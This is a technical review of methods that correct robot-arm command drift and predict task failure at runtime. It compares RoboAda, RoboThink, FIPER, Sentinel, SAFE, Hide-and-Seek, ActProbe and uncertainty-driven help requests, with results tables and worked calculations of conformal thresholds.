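| π0.5, new arm | 43% | 52% | 76% |
| π0.5, used arm | 43% | 50% | 74% |
| π0, new arm | 40% | 47% | 72% |
| π0, used arm | 38% | 49% | 71% |

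These gains are far larger than in simulation, where the method raised π0.5 from 49.1 to 56.6 per cent and π0 from 41.7 to 44.2 per cent. The reason is unclear, because each policy had first learned from demonstrations on the same arm, so its training already included the arm's usual errors. The year of use also made little difference to the errors or the success rates. The experiment shows that comparing commands with motion can help a real arm. However, Lee and colleagues did not add a hidden load or weaken a joint, so the experiment does not test the sudden changes that RoboAda is meant to handle.

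### A drift described in words: RoboThink

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent, by default Claude Opus 5.5, to estimate the arm's drift, a constant offset on every command. After each of the first three chunks, and then after every fourth, the agent receives recent camera images and a table of commanded and actual motion. A template turns its estimate into an instruction, such as "push right, slightly" for an arm that keeps pulling to the left.

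Policies cannot use such instructions without training. When the researchers added the text to Fast-WAM's normal instruction, its success rate under a random drift fell from 42 to 16 per cent. They therefore used a form of DAgger to train the part of the policy that outputs motion, so that it could use the text. The robot executed the policy's plan minus the agent's estimate of the drift, and this corrected plan became the training target.

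The policy could still have learned to ignore the text, because each recorded situation came with only one estimate and one matching target. In half of the training samples, the researchers replaced the estimate with an invented drift and changed the target to match, so the policy could reach the right target only by reading the text. In a trial with an eighth of the training episodes, this step raised success under a constant drift from 47 to 82 per cent.

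| Controller on LIBERO | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM alone | 9% | 42% | 96% |
| RoboThink | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Agent's estimate subtracted from the commands | 84% | 93% | 93% |

The last row suggests that the wording adds little, because once the agent has estimated the drift, subtracting it from the commands works about as well as describing it to a trained policy. The subtraction requires someone to know what each number in a command means, which RoboThink's policy learns on its own. The images also seem to add little, since a language model that received only the table of motions achieved 78 and 76 per cent under the two drifts.

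RoboAda makes much the same comparison as RoboThink's agent, but by regression, which adds 1 to 2 per cent to the time per step. With RoboThink, the robot waits about eight seconds for each call to the agent, and a successful episode took a median of 55 seconds instead of 11. RoboThink also lowered success by 7 points when there was no drift, partly because of the agent's false alarms. Its training covered only constant offsets, while RoboAda also models weakened and delayed commands. For a load that appears when the arm grasps an object, RoboThink raised success from 41 to 59 per cent. The researchers did not test the two methods on the same episodes, and they tested both only in simulation.

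The agent can, however, correct a mistake that does not show in the arm's motion. In one test the robot received the wrong task, and only the agent had the user's actual request. RoboAda would have helped the arm carry out the wrong task more accurately. The agent instead rewrote the instruction, and the robot ran its commands in reverse with the gripper open, then started again. It completed the requested task in 96 per cent of episodes with the agent and in none without it.

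## Predicting failure while the robot works: FIPER and other monitors

RoboAda corrects a robot arm's commands, but no correction helps once an object has slipped out of the gripper. For failures like this, an early warning is more useful, because a person or a backup controller can still step in. A runtime monitor uses the policy's inputs and outputs to estimate whether the task will fail.

### Unfamiliar scenes and failing runs

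Detecting when the camera shows something unlike the training data is not enough to predict failure, as test runs in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) show. In one simulated task, PushT, a policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The policy failed in 60 per cent of 150 runs with the ordinary block and in 71 per cent of 150 runs with an altered one. A monitor that flagged every run with the altered block and no others would catch about 107 failures but miss the 90 with the ordinary block. It would therefore catch 54 per cent of the failures and wrongly flag 42 per cent of the successes, which is not much better than guessing.

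Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered only the camera images of a simulated arm, in 100 runs per condition. A black rectangle over part of the image cut the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent, but no run with shifted colours failed. That is odd, because 43 runs with unaltered images failed, so the colour result is weak evidence that such shifts are harmless. The 43 failures are more informative because they happened in scenes with nothing new in them.

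Mahato and Ren also fitted a simple classifier to the policy's internal signals. In failed runs with the rectangle, it separated the steps shortly before the failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.97, although they tested it on the same tasks and starting positions they had used to fit it. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered runs, but the classifier still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run. A run can have hundreds of steps, so a low false-alarm rate per step can mean several false alarms per run.

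### Two signals in FIPER

FIPER (Römer et al.) raises an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. It needs no examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect on a real robot and could never cover every way of failing.

Random network distillation measures how unfamiliar an observation is. It uses two neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change, so it turns every observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network f learns to reproduce these numbers for observations from successful runs. The novelty score of an observation O is the difference that remains:

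‖f(O) − g(O)‖

The score is small for familiar observations, because f has learned the right outputs for them, and tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones, where training has not determined what f outputs. Both networks receive the observation after the policy's encoder has condensed it, so a change that the encoder filters out doesn't raise the score.

The second signal comes from the policy's commands. These policies generate action chunks from random noise, so the same observation can lead to different chunks. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 of them at once and compares where they would take the gripper. The variance of these positions would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has two good plans that are far apart. FIPER instead divides space into cells, finds the share p of samples in each cell, and computes the entropy:

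−Σ p·log₂ p

Suppose the policy samples 32 chunks. The entropy is 1 bit if half of them lead to one cell on the left and half to one on the right, however far apart the cells are, and 5 bits if each leads to a different cell, even if the cells are close together. FIPER adds up the entropy over the future steps in the chunk.

Policies often recover from a single odd moment, so FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps. When Römer and colleagues used only the current step, false alarms became much more common.

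### A threshold from fifty successful runs

FIPER has to decide how high a score must be to count as a warning. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using successful runs alone. Engineers record the highest score in each of M successful runs and sort these values. For a false-alarm target δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, where k is (M + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up. With 50 runs and a target of 5 per cent,

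k = 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49

The highest score of another successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 49th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9 per cent. With the 48th smallest as the threshold, the chance would be 3/51, or 5.9 per cent, which is above the target. These rates apply to complete runs, not single steps, because the method uses the highest score of each run.

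This argument doesn't depend on what the score measures. A monitor that output random numbers would have the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't indicate how many failures the monitor catches.

The 3.9 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs that engineers might collect. For about 28 per cent of such sets, the true false-alarm rate would be above 5 per cent. FIPER's two real-robot tasks had only ten calibration runs each, too few for a strict target. A new run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, so no threshold taken from these runs can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9 per cent.

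The guarantee also requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Suppose an arm picks up a hidden load, and its scores rise so much that half of its successful runs exceed the threshold. The false-alarm rate is then 50 per cent, but the calibration data do not show this.

FIPER sets a separate threshold for each of its two scores. It raises an alarm only when both scores are too high at once, so alarms cannot be more frequent than either warning alone, and the same limit applies. The proof assumes that the runs used to train f are different from those used to set the threshold, but Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both. Novelty scores are probably lower on the runs used to train f than on new runs, which would make the threshold too low.

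### Results on five tasks

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, with 300 to 800 runs each, and on two real robots, with 20 runs each. In the real tasks, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. The results table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The alarm time is a percentage of the longest permitted run. The last column shows the most accurate of four earlier monitors on each task.

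| Task | FIPER's accuracy | FIPER's alarm time | Best earlier monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66% | 32% | 67%, alarm at 48% |
| Stacking blocks | 73% | 28% | 75%, alarm at 19% |
| PushT | 71% | 32% | 71%, alarm at 52% |
| Folding a rope | 85% | 33% | 67%, alarm at 44% |
| Pushing a chair | 96% | 27% | 92%, alarm at 26% |
| Average | 78% | 30% | 69%, alarm at 35% |

FIPER's main advantage is consistency. On each simulated task, a different earlier monitor matched or slightly beat it, but none of them did well on all five. An alarm at 30 per cent may also be later than it sounds, because the percentage is a share of the permitted steps, and a run can end well before reaching that limit. An average run of the chair task lasted 8 steps out of a permitted 22, so an alarm at 27 per cent came after about six steps.

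These results use a threshold set separately for each moment of a run. This makes FIPER more sensitive but gives up the conformal guarantee, which does hold for a constant threshold, as in the calculation above, and for a band that follows the typical course of the score.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
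| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Conformal constant, one score enough for an alarm | 93% | 57% | 20% |

An operator therefore has to choose between missing more than a quarter of the failures and interrupting more than a third of the successful runs. The false-alarm targets in these tests ranged from 1 to 10 per cent, so even the two versions with guarantees raised more false alarms than intended. This does not contradict the proof, because most of the test runs had altered scenes and the calibration runs did not.

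### Consistency and progress: Sentinel

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents Sentinel, which also needs no failure data and combines two checks. The first, STAC, looks for erratic behaviour. Successive action chunks overlap, so the policy plans some future steps twice. STAC samples many chunks each time and measures how much the distribution of plans for the shared steps has changed. The second check uses a vision-language model to judge from camera images whether the task is progressing. It is meant to catch a policy that moves smoothly and consistently but makes no progress on the task.

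Römer and colleagues included STAC, without the progress check, among the four earlier monitors. Its accuracy averaged 68 per cent, with an alarm at 42 per cent of the longest run, and reached 88 per cent on the chair task. The score can rise when nothing is wrong, for example when a robot that can go left or right settles on left and the distribution of plans changes sharply. STAC also adds up its score over the whole run. Römer and colleagues found that this catches failures largely because failed runs last longer, which leaves less time to intervene.

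Monitors that query a vision-language model are slow. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one, though not Sentinel's, in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement and reached a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent. Their own method took a millisecond and reached 84 per cent.

### Inside the policy: SAFE and Hide-and-Seek

SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, reads a VLA's internal features, the numbers the VLA uses to compute its next action. A small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, turns these features into a failure score. Engineers usually know whether a run failed but not when it went wrong, so SAFE treats every step of a failed run as a failure during training. If an arm grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE also labels the correct grasp as a failure.

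Park and colleagues' method, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same kind of data but compares only the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

loss = max(0, m − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run)

Here m is the desired gap. With m = 1 and highest scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7. Training reduces it by raising the first score and lowering the second, without targeting the normal-looking steps of the failed run. A second loss splits each failed run where its score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

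The table gives the monitors' balanced accuracy on tasks they had not trained on. The false-alarm targets were 15 to 25 per cent, looser than FIPER's.

| Policy and tasks | STAC | FIPER's entropy score alone | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 62% | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| π0, simulated | 49% | 61% | 80% | 89% |
| π0.5, simulated | 59% | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | Not tested | Not tested | 80% | 91% |
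| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | Not tested | Not tested | 88% | 97% |

Failed runs seem to be valuable training data, since the two monitors that learned from them did best, but collecting them on a real robot means letting it fail. On the cube tasks used in training, SAFE did slightly better than Hide-and-Seek, at 99 against 97 per cent, so Hide-and-Seek's advantage is mostly on new tasks.

FIPER's entropy score averaged 74 per cent accuracy in its own paper but about 60 per cent here. The policies and tasks differ between the two papers, so a monitor's accuracy on one policy is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

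### Commands alone: ActProbe

A monitor like SAFE needs access to the policy's internals, which the maker of a commercial policy may not allow. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the commands. It computes two numbers from each new action chunk. One is the average squared difference between the new chunk and the previous one over the steps they share, a version of STAC that needs no extra samples. The other is the overall size of the commands, because large corrections often precede a failure. A small recurrent network combines these numbers with the elapsed time and a description of the task. Like SAFE, it learns from failed and successful runs.

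Huang and colleagues measured how well each monitor separated failed from successful runs using only the first quarter of each run. On new tasks, ActProbe had an average AUROC of 0.74 over four combinations of policy and benchmark, compared with 0.65 for the strongest version of SAFE. An AUROC of 0.74 means that when a failed run is paired with a successful one, the successful run has the higher failure score in about a quarter of pairs. On tasks used in training, a version of SAFE did better than ActProbe in two of five settings.

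Elapsed time may explain part of the result. Failed runs usually continue to the time limit, while successful ones end early. If the first quarter means a quarter of each run's actual length, the monitor receives more steps and a later clock reading from a failed run than from a successful one.

### A full mug that looks empty

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a mug that looks empty but is full. None of these monitors can detect the extra weight until the arm touches the mug, because until then their inputs are the same as for an empty mug.

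Once the arm starts to lift, the monitors may register different signs.

| Monitor | Signal | Needs failed runs | Possible sign of the load during lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Novelty of observations, spread of plans | No | An unusually low arm, if the policy also becomes undecided |
| Sentinel | Changes of plan, progress in images | No | Repeated replanning, or no progress |
| SAFE and Hide-and-Seek | Internal features of the policy | Yes | Features like those in earlier failures |
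| ActProbe | Changes of plan, size of commands | Yes | Repeated replanning, or large corrections |

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its conditions are met, which could be a drawback here. If a policy plans confidently from an arm position that is too low, the entropy stays low and there is no alarm. ActProbe may miss a load that only slows the arm down, because the policy can keep sending the same ordinary action chunk. A progress check would eventually detect the slowdown. Comparing commands with the arm's actual motion would be more direct, similar to comparing predicted and actual images in the RoboAda experiments.

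The main experiments with these monitors changed the shape, position or appearance of objects, or the task itself, but not a load. FIPER's rope task comes closest to including a hidden context variable. Römer and colleagues sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The rotation isn't visible in the first camera images and becomes apparent only several steps later, when the arm puts one end of the rope down and the rope springs back. The rotation caused two of the task's ten failures. The published accuracy covers all ten together, so it is unclear whether FIPER caught these two.

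### Stopping to ask for help

The Technical University of Munich's press release *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, 23 November 2026) describes a robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for a person to show it the movement. The researchers retrain the policy on such uncertain situations, which reduces the amount of training by up to 20 per cent, according to the release. Stopping is easier for an arm on a fixed base than for a walking humanoid, which needs a working policy to stay upright.

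The description matches two papers from the same group. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, provide the measure of uncertainty and the rule for retraining. Their policies generate an action chunk by starting from random numbers and moving them towards a finished chunk in ten small steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity, the direction and speed of that movement. The researchers train two copies of the policy on the same data in different random orders, and compare their velocities v₁ and v₂ by averaging

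s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

over the steps, where s runs from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for a finished chunk. The factor is 0.11 at s = 0.1 but 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement about the details of a nearly finished chunk counts most.

This score differs from FIPER's entropy. If the training data show that a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, both copies learn both options and agree. They disagree where the data were too sparse to determine what the robot should do, which is where more demonstrations would help.

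Used as an alarm with a conformal threshold, the disagreement score had an average balanced accuracy of 72 per cent across two simulated benchmarks and three real tasks, compared with 64 per cent for the best earlier monitor and 61 per cent for FIPER's entropy score alone. The disagreement score raised no alarm in 81 per cent of successful runs, which, given its balanced accuracy, implies that it caught only about 63 per cent of failures. Using four copies instead of two raised the accuracy in the real tasks from 73 to 78 per cent, but each new chunk then took about two and a half times as long to compute as without a monitor.

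For retraining, the method scores a pool of possible starting scenes before the robot attempts any of them. It chooses tasks with high average uncertainty more often, picks the most uncertain scene within the chosen task, and requests a demonstration starting from that scene. On three real tasks with a limit of 150 demonstrations, average success, including partial credit for partly completed tasks, reached 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the best alternative selection method. The other methods needed at least 30 more demonstrations to reach the same success rates, if they reached them at all. Thirty is 20 per cent of 150, which may be where the figure in the press release comes from.

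These experiments tested the alarm and the retraining separately. The demonstrations began from scenes the method had selected in advance, not from the point where a running robot had stopped, so the experiments do not show how well the complete cycle in the press release works.

The release also describes adding a small module, called an adapter, for each new skill so that the policy does not forget old ones. This matches the method in *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The original policy stays frozen, and during use the robot activates the adapter whose training data most resemble the current situation. After learning five tasks one after another, a real arm succeeded in an average of 64 per cent of attempts across all five, compared with 40 per cent for a policy retrained on a mixture of old and new data. With ten attempts per task, single results vary a lot. For example, success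 at placing a half-kilogram coffee pot went from 20 to 50 to 30 per cent as the arm learned the later tasks.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) argues that a robot should ask the user a question when an instruction is unclear, and request retraining on new data when its policy cannot perform the movement at all. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a separate monitor that uses the policy's uncertainty about each part of its output to find the steps at which the robot should ask for help.

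A hidden load would be difficult for the Munich system. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues warn that some scenes "look simple" but are hard because of complex contact between objects. The full mug is a similar case. Both copies of the policy would confidently plan to lift an empty mug, so the method would not request a demonstration. Adding demonstrations with full mugs might not help either, because the policy would then have two different movements for the same image, and both copies would learn the same mixture of the two. Their disagreement would stay low, and the method would still not request a demonstration.
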